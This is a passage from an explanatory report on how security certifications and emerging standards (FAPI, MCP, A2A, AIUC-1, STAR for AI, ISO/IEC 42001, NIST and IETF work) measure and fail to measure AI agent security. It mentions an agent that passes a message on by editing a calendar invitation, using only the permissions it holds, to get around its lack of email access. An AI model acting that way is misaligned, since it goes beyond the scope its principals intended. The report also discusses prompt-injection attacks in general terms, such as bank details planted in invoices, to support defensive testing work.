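The foundation also publishes free test software. When testing a bank's server, the software acts as an app, sends both correct and deliberately faulty requests, and checks the server's responses. SecurityBrief UK reports that in a newer set of tests, for digital identity, implementers submit their own test logs and the foundation publishes the successful ones. That programme follows the model the foundation already used for FAPI, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation completes digital identity conformance tests*.

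The OpenID Foundation's *Certifications in Numbers* records 4,935 certifications for 1,824 installations, some of which hold several. About four-fifths of the certifications are for versions of FAPI. Regulation probably explains much of FAPI's share. The Paypers reports that certification in Brazil began as a voluntary scheme and later became a condition of taking part in open banking. A draft standard from Open Finance UAE likewise bars an app from registering for live use until it has passed the foundation's security tests.

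FAPI certification results are comparable because every server faces the same tests for a given version. But a server can only pass or fail, so the results don't show which of two certified banks is safer. The tests also don't cover risks such as an employee selling customer data.

A pass can cover different things in different schemes. The OBL's *Conformance Certification Service*, for UK open banking, lets each implementer decide which functions, data fields and brands its certificate covers. Self-testing is also a weakness, because a bank could test a carefully prepared copy of its server and run a different one. The OpenID Foundation announced independent testing for 2026, alongside self-certification, in *Leading organisations join OIDF independent conformance test program*.

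### Which conditions hold for agents?

The three standards differ on four points that affect whether an outsider can compare results.

| | TLS grades | PCI DSS | FAPI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow property | Yes: how a server sets up encryption | No: twelve areas of a whole business | Yes: how a server or app handles sign-in and access |
| A repeatable test | Yes, while the grading rules stay the same | Partly: assessors select samples and use judgement | Yes: everyone uses the same software |
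| Outside observation | Anyone can run the test | An assessor sees the systems, but the public doesn't | The implementer runs the test; the public sees who passed |
| A consequence for failing | Browser warnings for some faults | Possible fines | Exclusion from the market where certification is compulsory |

Some parts of an agent deployment fit the FAPI model well. A tester can send the payment system an expired token, or one meant for the mail service, and check that it refuses both. This tests a narrow property, and a server with fixed rules should give the same answer every time. Failing the test would also have a consequence if companies refused to connect to servers that failed. The test could catch some of the login flaws that Zhou and colleagues found in MCP servers.

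Resistance to prompt injection is much harder to grade publicly than a website's TLS configuration. The result depends on the attack, the task, the model and its instructions, and it can change from one attempt to the next. Outsiders usually can't test a deployment without the company's permission, and browsers don't warn users when it has failed a test. A certificate for the whole deployment would therefore be more like a PCI DSS assessment than a TLS grade.

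### Official tests for MCP and A2A

Both protocols have official test software. The MCP software connects to a client or server, exchanges messages with it and compares the replies with the specification. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* lists tests for the opening exchange, listing and calling tools, and some login procedures. Anyone can run them, including a company testing its own payment server.

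Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* uses the results to sort the official development kits into three tiers. The top tier requires a 100% pass rate and the middle tier 80%, while the lowest has no minimum. The pass rate excludes tests of experimental features and any test whose accuracy is in dispute. The project can move a top-tier kit down if a test keeps failing for four weeks. Developers of top-tier kits must also fix critical bugs, including serious security flaws, within seven days.

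These tiers help developers choose a kit, and quick repairs have some value given the flaws in the official Python kit. But the tiers don't rate the finished servers. A company can build a server with a top-tier kit and still let the agent release any payment.

The tests mostly cover behaviour that the other program can observe. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* now requires a test for each new rule about such behaviour, or a written reason for leaving it out. It exempts rules about what a client displays and security advice on how developers should harden their software. Breaking a recommendation produces only a warning, so a client that never asks Maria to confirm a payment can pass.

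One of the login tests checks that a client can register itself automatically with a login server. Automatic registration is the feature behind the most common login flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. Passing the test shows that the feature works for that client, but not that it is secure, because the test doesn't show whether the server limits who else can register.

The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, written for version 0.3.0, gives something closer to a grade, with four levels from "non-compliant" to "full-featured". To reach the "recommended" level, which the project calls production-ready, an agent must pass all the mandatory tests, at least 85% of the tests of features it declares, and at least 75% of the quality tests. The quality tests cover areas such as simultaneous requests, unusual characters and recovery from errors, but not attempts to manipulate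 the agent.

The kit tests an agent's features, including its authentication methods. An agent given 20 tests in that group can fail three and still reach 85%, and the published thresholds don't rule out an authentication failure among the three. An agent that declares fewer features also gets fewer tests. The score is therefore a poor guide to security, although it can help a developer find faults. The A2A Project has begun to rebuild the kit for version 1.0.

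Organisations may not use an available test, or may fail it. Kin Lane, who writes about software interfaces, collected agent cards for a public directory and reported in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026) that most did not follow the specification. *The A2A Standard* (2026), from Lane's own firm, API Evangelist, counted 65 organisations with a card, but a conforming client could read the cards of only ten. Those ten scored lower on the firm's measure of interface maturity than 41 organisations with faulty cards. Anyone can check from outside whether a card is readable, much as they can check a TLS setting, but a readable card evidently isn't a sign of good engineering elsewhere.

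The Agentic AI Foundation offers the first official MCP certification, which could add to the confusion because it tests whether a person understands the protocol. A supplier's employees can hold it even if no one has certified the supplier's software.

### AIUC-1, STAR for AI and ISO/IEC 42001

Several organisations now offer broader certificates for AI. Three of the main schemes examine quite different things:

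| | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Controls, and an agent's behaviour under attack | Security controls for AI services | How an organisation manages its AI systems |
| Who does the testing | The scheme's owner attacks the agent; an auditor reviews other evidence | The company at Level 1; an outside auditor as well at Level 2 | An accredited certification body |
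| How often | Attack tests every quarter and an audit every year | At Level 2, partly set by the underlying audit | A three-year certificate with yearly follow-up audits |
| What the public can see | A badge or registry entry | The level, badges and questionnaire | The certificate and the services it covers |
| Holders include | Cursor and Fieldguide | Microsoft and Zendesk, the first at Level 2 | AWS, Microsoft and Anthropic |

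AIUC-1 is the only one of the three designed around attacks on an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for auditors, says certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents. Fieldguide's announcement includes praise from the head of Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit companies against AIUC-1.

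According to a description on the Cloud Security Alliance website, preparation for certification usually takes four to eight weeks, during which AIUC looks for gaps and then helps the company close them. This can make an agent safer, but the final certificate doesn't show how many attacks worked at the start or how much help the company needed.

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor chooses which agent, tools and data to include, and can satisfy some controls with documents alone. If a vendor gets its invoice agent certified with permission only to draft payments, the test doesn't cover a customer's deployment that lets the same agent release them.

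Zeltser's more serious concern is that AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated and inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. That gives them a reason to test carefully, but only for losses their policies cover, and only if expected claims exceed the income from selling more certificates and policies. Independent auditors who could also run the attacks would be a better safeguard.

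The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI starts from a questionnaire. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* describes a version with 247 controls and 320 questions. At Level 1, a company answers the questions about itself and can have software check the answers. At Level 2, it adds an outside audit under ISO/IEC 27001 (a general security standard), ISO/IEC 42001, or SOC 2 (a kind of audit report that many software companies already have).

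The checking software, called Valid-AI-ted, uses a language model to grade what a company has written. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced it for cloud providers, companies received their scores privately and only a badge was public. Members could resubmit without limit, and others up to ten times. The badge doesn't show whether a company that failed at first improved its security before trying again or just described the same controls more fully.

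A company may also answer "yes" in the questionnaire for a control that has minor gaps. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows this if the company documents the gaps and sets a date for fixing them. This is a sensible way to encourage honest answers, but counting the yeses would be a bad way to compare companies.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, with requirements such as assigning responsibility and assessing risk. Auditors check whether an organisation has suitable processes and follows them. Of the three schemes, it has the most established oversight, because accreditation bodies approve the certifiers and ISO (2025) has published a separate standard for them, ISO/IEC 42006. This oversight makes the certificate more trustworthy as evidence of good management, but the audit does not test the agent.

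A certificate can cover less than the company name on it suggests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock. It passed the first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. Customers can't rely on that certificate for other AWS services. The audit examined a management system, so the lack of findings doesn't mean that attacks failed.

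The number of certificate holders is only partly known. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, including 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains the levels but not how many holders there are. Without these totals, a buyer can't tell whether it is unusual for a supplier to lack a certificate.

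### Can a buyer rank two certificate holders?

The public STAR Registry is a good place to try comparing companies' security, because it lists the different schemes in one place. Since June 2026, companies listed there have been able to add an AIUC-1 badge, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) includes AIUC-1, and *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) includes ISO/IEC 42001.

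The two entries don't show which company is more secure. Fieldguide's AIUC-1 badge is evidence that testers have attacked its agents, while Anthropic's certificate is evidence about how it manages AI. Fieldguide says it also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but having more certificates doesn't show that it is more secure, because a company may have fewer simply because it applied for fewer.

Two holders of the same certificate are no easier to rank. Suppose the finance director is comparing two invoice agents that both have AIUC-1 certificates. In the quarterly tests, planted bank details might have worked against one agent in 1 case out of 1,000 and against the other in 40. Both would still get the same certificate if they met the requirements. The dates of their certificates may also matter, because AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally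 accredited for the scheme.

The director can learn more by asking for the reports behind the badges. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results. If both suppliers disclosed results for the same attacks and the same number of attempts, along with how much useful work their agents completed, she could begin to compare them. She would still have to repeat the test with her own permissions and invoices.

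AIUC may be better placed to rank these companies than any of their customers. An insurer that charges according to risk has to judge which agent is more likely to cause a loss, and it could use both test results and claims to decide. The director might therefore learn more from two quotes for the same cover than from two identical certificates, provided the insurer bases its prices on security and not mainly on the customer's size.

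## Why is it hard to agree on standards for agents?

The finance director could skip the insurance quotes if both suppliers ran the same attack tests and published the results. But someone would first have to write the tests, and both suppliers would have to accept them. By early December 2026, at least eight organisations were working on standards that affect agents. They had made much more progress on connecting agents than on verifying agents' identity or testing their security.

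### Who is writing the standards?

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST wants industry to develop the standards, with the US leading in international standards bodies. It also wants open-source communities to develop and maintain protocols, and researchers to study agents' security and identity. It began by asking for public comments, which were due on 9 March for agent security and 2 April for identity. From April, NIST planned to hold sessions on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

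Riggs and colleagues then summarised the comments on security, and NIST staff wrote two posts on agent identity, in August (NIST) and October (Booth). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and ways to counter them, with comments open until 18 December. None of these publications gives programmers a new protocol to implement, because NIST set out to write voluntary guidelines to inform the standards that industry develops.

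The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and TLS, is considering a protocol of its own. Participants met in Vienna on 23 July to discuss a working group called agentproto. Dave Raggett described the plan on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. The group would write a general framework, a protocol for long-running sessions between agents or between agents and tools, and a protocol for agents that work on tasks together. It would probably build on existing protocols such as A2A. In their slides for the meeting, the organisers described the scope as the framework and the session, and left related questions to other groups.

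It's unclear how the meeting ended. A week later, Hayes (2026) reported in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* that the group had its charter, although participants had rejected the proposed scope by 124 votes to 38. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe the shows of hands as non-binding and leave the decision to the mailing list, so the report of a charter was probably premature. The vote count also needs confirmation. In July, the organisers were still asking whether the problem was well defined and whether the IETF was the right place to solve it.

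| Organisation | Its part of the problem | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidance on agents' security and identity | Consultations, posts and a draft vocabulary |
| IETF | Agent sessions, proof of identity for automated web visitors, audit records | Drafts, working groups and exploratory meetings |
| W3C | Agent identity on the web | A proposal for a community group |
| OpenID Foundation | Sign-in, and trust between organisations | Advice on threats to agents; its tests for banks are already in use |
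| FIDO Alliance | Tracing an agent's actions to a person | Requirements that its head published |
| Linux Foundation | MCP and A2A | Published protocols with wide industry support |
| ISO | Management of AI | Certificates in use, but without attack tests |
| ITU | A common format for security events | Backing from member states in December 2025 |

Of the organizations in the table, only the Linux Foundation has a finished protocol made for agents. The IETF may add another topic, because a November session considered forming a group on audit records. The session's agenda lists agentproto as related work.

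### The December 2026 consortium

The newest group consists of OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. In Interoperable Context, an open letter last updated on 7 December 2026, they promise to support standards that let customers move their "context" from one agent to another. Context includes knowledge bases, instructions, plugins and documents that an agent has produced. If the accounts department switched to another vendor's agent, it could take along its written instructions for checking invoices.

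The promise has exceptions. The four companies accept that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may stay with one agent or platform, and that providers may need to protect information about their models. If the old agent has learned from months of corrections that one supplier often sends the same invoice twice, the new agent might have to learn this again.

The companies propose to build on MCP, AGENTS.md (a file of instructions for coding agents), Agent Skills and Agent Plugins. They promise to "adopt and extend" existing standards and to develop new ones where none exist. This is better than starting again, although an extension that only four companies support would create a new incompatibility. Anthropic, which started MCP, and Google, which started A2A, weren't among the members.

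The letter contains no commitments on authentication, permissions or security tests. Its main effect on security may come from what customers carry over from their old agent to a new one. If the accounts department told the old agent to accept changes of bank details by email, the new agent will follow the same bad rule.

### Two firms that both want a standard

Companies can fail to agree even when they would all profit from agreement. Suppose firm A has built its products around protocol X and firm B around protocol Y. In each cell below, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's, in millions of euros.

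| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both firms do better if they use the same standard than if they use different ones, since even the firm that gives way earns 2 instead of 1. Once both use X, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true of Y. Economists call such an outcome an equilibrium. This game has one equilibrium that A prefers and another that B prefers, and the payoffs don't determine which one the firms will reach.

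Each firm may therefore hold out in the hope that the other gives way. The game has a third equilibrium in which both choose at random, with each picking its own protocol two-thirds of the time. The chance of a mismatch is then:

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56%

Each firm earns about 1.67 on average, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's protocol. Tossing a coin to choose the protocol would give each an average of 2.5. A could also pay B half a million to accept X, which would leave each with 2.5.

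Firms can also try to move first. If A releases X, signs up customers and can't easily abandon it, B's best reply is to accept X and earn 2. This gives both firms a reason to release a standard early and promote it heavily, even if it isn't ready.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that developers have largely settled on MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents, while identity and delegation have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards compared downloads and other signs of use in November and found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most used. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth had the most downloads among the identity projects, but it shows only which agent is making a request, not whom the agent acts for or what it may do.

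Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has a stake in the contest. Wallsten and Lam (2026), of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, reached a similar view in *Securing AI Agent Systems* after collecting more than 80 comments that companies and others sent to NIST. They note that several commenters promote their own approach to identity as the foundation. GoDaddy, for instance, which sells web domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. If NIST chose one firm's design, every other firm would have to build to it, and the chosen firm could keep an advantage for years. Wallsten and Lam think the industry is currently too fragmented for one firm to dictate the result.

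The game leaves out customers. If Y were safer but A moved first, both firms would settle on X, and neither would have a reason to switch on its own.

### Overlapping groups

Several groups are working on agent identity at once. A proposal for a W3C community group on the subject lists four others that the new group expects to coordinate with: another W3C community group, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a group at the OpenID Foundation and the IETF group behind WIMSE. Any two of these five groups could end up with conflicting rules.

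Efforts also overlap within the IETF. The proposal for agentproto, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, lists several drafts that other participants had already written. Judging by their titles, two deal with authorisation and two with carrying agents' messages over the same new transport technology. In March, the IETF held a session largely to find out who was doing what. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* includes work at W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks.

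The people behind agentproto expected to coordinate with outside projects through participants who belong to both. Unlike Google, a software firm with twelve employees can't send staff to every meeting.

Heather Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, is less worried about overlap. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, she finds less direct duplication between the two organisations than one might expect (Flanagan, 2026). She warns that groups with "AI" in their descriptions can look like rivals even when they are working on different problems. For example, one IETF group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, while a separate group, Web Bot Auth, works on authenticating the programs that visit a site.

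Flanagan is probably right about most of the work on AI and the web, but agent identity seems to have more groups working on it. Even groups that divide the work neatly have to make their results work together. A full record of the chair payment might need one group's method of identifying the agent, another's record of delegation and a third's audit format, so the accounts department would have to wait until all three were ready.

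### Five MCP releases in twenty months

MCP reached its fifth release in July 2026, twenty months after Anthropic published the protocol, so releases came five months apart on average. NIST published its questions on agent security on 8 January, and the summary of the answers followed in May. At that pace, a standards body could spend most of the time between two MCP releases collecting and summarising comments on the earlier one.

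On 23 July, participants at the IETF's Vienna meeting discussed a group that would write a protocol for sessions, including sessions between agents and tools. Five days later, the new revision of MCP removed sessions. The IETF's idea may still be useful, since two agents that spend two days checking a bank account need some way to keep track of their progress. But anyone who had drafted a standard around MCP's sessions that spring would have had to rewrite it.

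Slower revision can also leave risky features in place longer. The July release of MCP marked automatic registration, which is risky, for removal. If MCP changed only every three years, developers might have kept building automatic registration into new servers until 2027 or later.

### Systems that accept only a key

According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), most services that sell direct access to language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys in March. A company could therefore give its accounts agent a ten-minute token for the payment system and still have to keep a permanent key for the model. Some companies run a gateway between the agent and the model just to keep the key away from the agent. Model services are among the newest systems a company uses, so older ones, such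 as a fifteen-year-old order database, are unlikely to support short-lived tokens either.

Long chains of delegation are even harder. The OpenID Foundation notes that with existing token formats, the service at the end of a chain may receive only the last agent's name.

A new format would give a complete record only if every system in the chain supported it. If each of five systems has an 80% chance of supporting it, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵). The first companies to upgrade would gain little, so everyone has a reason to wait. Meanwhile, staff take shortcuts. For example, members of the foundation's group report that private equity firms let AI assistants sign in to email and document systems as one of the partners.

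### What counts as an agent?

Anyone writing a standard for agents has to decide which programs it covers. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that "agent" had no settled definition and called this "in some ways" a healthy sign, because developers were still trying very different designs. Its working definition is an AI system that can determine what actions to take and then take them. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous, adaptive software that uses AI models to complete a specific task.

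Suppose a program uses a language model to copy the amount and bank account from each invoice, and ordinary code then drafts the payment. This program is probably not an agent under Anthropic's definition, because the model never chooses an action, but it may well be one under the IETF's. An attacker could mislead this program too by planting text in an invoice, so excluding it from a security standard would be risky, but including it would extend the standard to a large amount of ordinary office software.

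Even the name for agents has changed. In January, NIST asked about "AI agents". In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) used "SI agents", for "super intelligence", with much the same definition. The NIST centre that asked the January questions is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A company that searches for guidance on AI agents could miss the newer document, though the change is otherwise harmless.

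People also disagree about what counts as a security failure. Anthropic describes an agent that lacks email access and instead passes on a message by editing the text of a calendar invitation. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it uses only permissions it has. NIST's usual definition of an incident requires an act "without lawful authority", so this case may not qualify. Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft raised the same objection. Until someone settles this question, firms' incident counts won't be comparable.

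### Test results that stay private

In theory, buyers could get firms to publish test results without a rule requiring it. The firm with the lowest attack success rate would publish first to win customers. The second-best firm would follow so that buyers didn't mistake it for one of the worst, and so on until only the worst firm stayed silent.

This hasn't happened with agents. Neelou and colleagues found little public evidence for the defences they scored, and the Cloud Security Alliance gave cloud providers their questionnaire scores in private.

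One reason is that buyers can't tell which published figure is best. Anthropic writes that agent security is improving but that "there is no agreed-upon way to measure by how much". A firm that publishes an honest result may look worse than a rival that used an easier test. Publishing details may also help attackers choose their methods. Firms keep results private partly because there is no common test, and a common test is harder to develop without those results.

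### National rivalry

NIST said in its February announcement that it hoped to spread the benefits of agents "across the world" while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Other governments may find the second aim less appealing. A country whose companies have a rival protocol is like firm B, which gains from agreement but would rather agree on Y. These competing national interests matter most at ISO, whose members are national standards bodies, and at the ITU, whose members are states.

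There is little evidence so far that rivalry has blocked a standard for agents. The ITU's member states backed a common format for security events, and Japan's committee for the ISO work on AI sent comments to NIST. Rivalry may affect timing more. Anthropic warned that overly restrictive rules on agents could cause the US to lose ground to countries that care less about security.

### Should standards come early or late?

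Supporters of early standards argue that the damage from waiting builds up, because every agent that a company connects with a permanent key this year will have to be converted later. Anthropic also argues that most criminals still earn more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, and expects this to change as agents gain access to more valuable systems. The time before then is a chance to prepare. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives its clients a more self-interested reason to take part early, which is to shape the standards before they influence purchasing rules and supervision.

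The argument for waiting is that nobody knows yet which designs work best. Anthropic also argues this and warns that prescriptive rules could lock in a poor choice. Waiting suits Anthropic, whose protocol, MCP, already leads the market, but MCP's history supports the argument. A binding standard written in 2025 might have required every server to support sessions, which MCP's maintainers dropped a year later.

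Early rules can also harm competition. Wallsten and Lam point out that compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. Only ACT, a trade association for app developers, raised this directly with NIST. It warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

Mistakes in a required protocol are harder to correct than mistakes in a vocabulary or test method. Developers have to rework adapters at many companies to fix a protocol, while testers can publish a new version of a vocabulary or test method and start using it. It therefore makes sense to start with vocabulary and test methods, along with a few safeguards that suit almost any design, such as a separate identity for each agent. Anthropic likewise thinks NIST can contribute most through terminology and measurement.

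Testing shouldn't wait for the protocols to settle. In SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt Labs, which sells security testing, welcomed industry-led standards but said they wouldn't prevent abuse by themselves. He wanted continuous testing to develop in parallel. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the attacks that succeeded in COPEX without breaking any rule of MCP support his view.

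### Four possible remedies

The first is a small mandatory core, which would give the parties less to argue about. It might require a separate identity for each agent, tokens that expire within minutes, and systems that refuse tokens meant for another service. The OpenID Foundation calls separate identities its most important recommendation and wants guidance to include maximum token lifetimes. Such rules work with either X or Y and should still apply after the next revision of MCP.

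NIST could add the core to its existing security frameworks. The most common request in the comments that Wallsten and Lam reviewed was to extend those frameworks instead of creating a new one. But WorkOS found that many developers omit checks that MCP already requires, so the core would need a conformance test. The core also wouldn't stop an agent from accepting a bank account number planted by an attacker.

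A company gives up less by accepting a rival's protocol if a neutral body maintains it. If A hands X to an independent foundation, B has less reason to fear that A will change it to suit its own products. The payoffs for agreeing on X might move from (3, 2) to (2.6, 2.4). Anthropic has taken this step with MCP, and Google has with A2A.

A neutral host can't guarantee neutral decisions, however. Anthropic had already donated MCP when OX Security published its findings, but according to OX, Anthropic was still the one that declined to change the protocol. Backers of a shared host can also start groups outside it. Microsoft and OpenAI, two of the main supporters of the Agentic AI Foundation, have now started a separate working group with NVIDIA and Notion.

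Purchasing requirements are more forceful. Suppose a government buys only agents that use X, and its business is worth 3 to each firm. B now earns 5 if both firms use X and 4 if only B does, but at most 3 if it uses Y. Each firm will therefore choose X whatever the other does. Brazil similarly required FAPI certification for taking part in open banking.

Voluntary guidance can become a requirement without anyone deciding to make it one. Wallsten and Lam expect courts, insurers and government buyers to treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, even if NIST calls it voluntary. If a large buyer picks the wrong protocol, everyone else could be stuck with it. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for a result, such as a payment system that refuses expired tokens, and letting the supplier choose the protocol. But buyers don't yet have an agreed test for resistance to prompt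 injection that they could put in a contract.

The remaining proposal is to let firms share results without publishing them. Riggs and colleagues report that commenters wanted the government to help organisations share information. Wallsten and Lam describe two proposals in more detail: industry centres where companies exchange threat warnings, and a catalogue of AI flaws modelled on the public list of software vulnerabilities. An industry centre could also collect attack success rates, remove the firms' names and tell each member how its invoice agent compares with those of other members.

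The group would have to be fairly large. If two firms average 4%, the one that scored 3% can work out that the other scored 5%. The members would also have to run the same test, because keeping their results secret wouldn't make them comparable. The finance director, as an outsider, would see only the average unless her supplier agreed to show her its own result.
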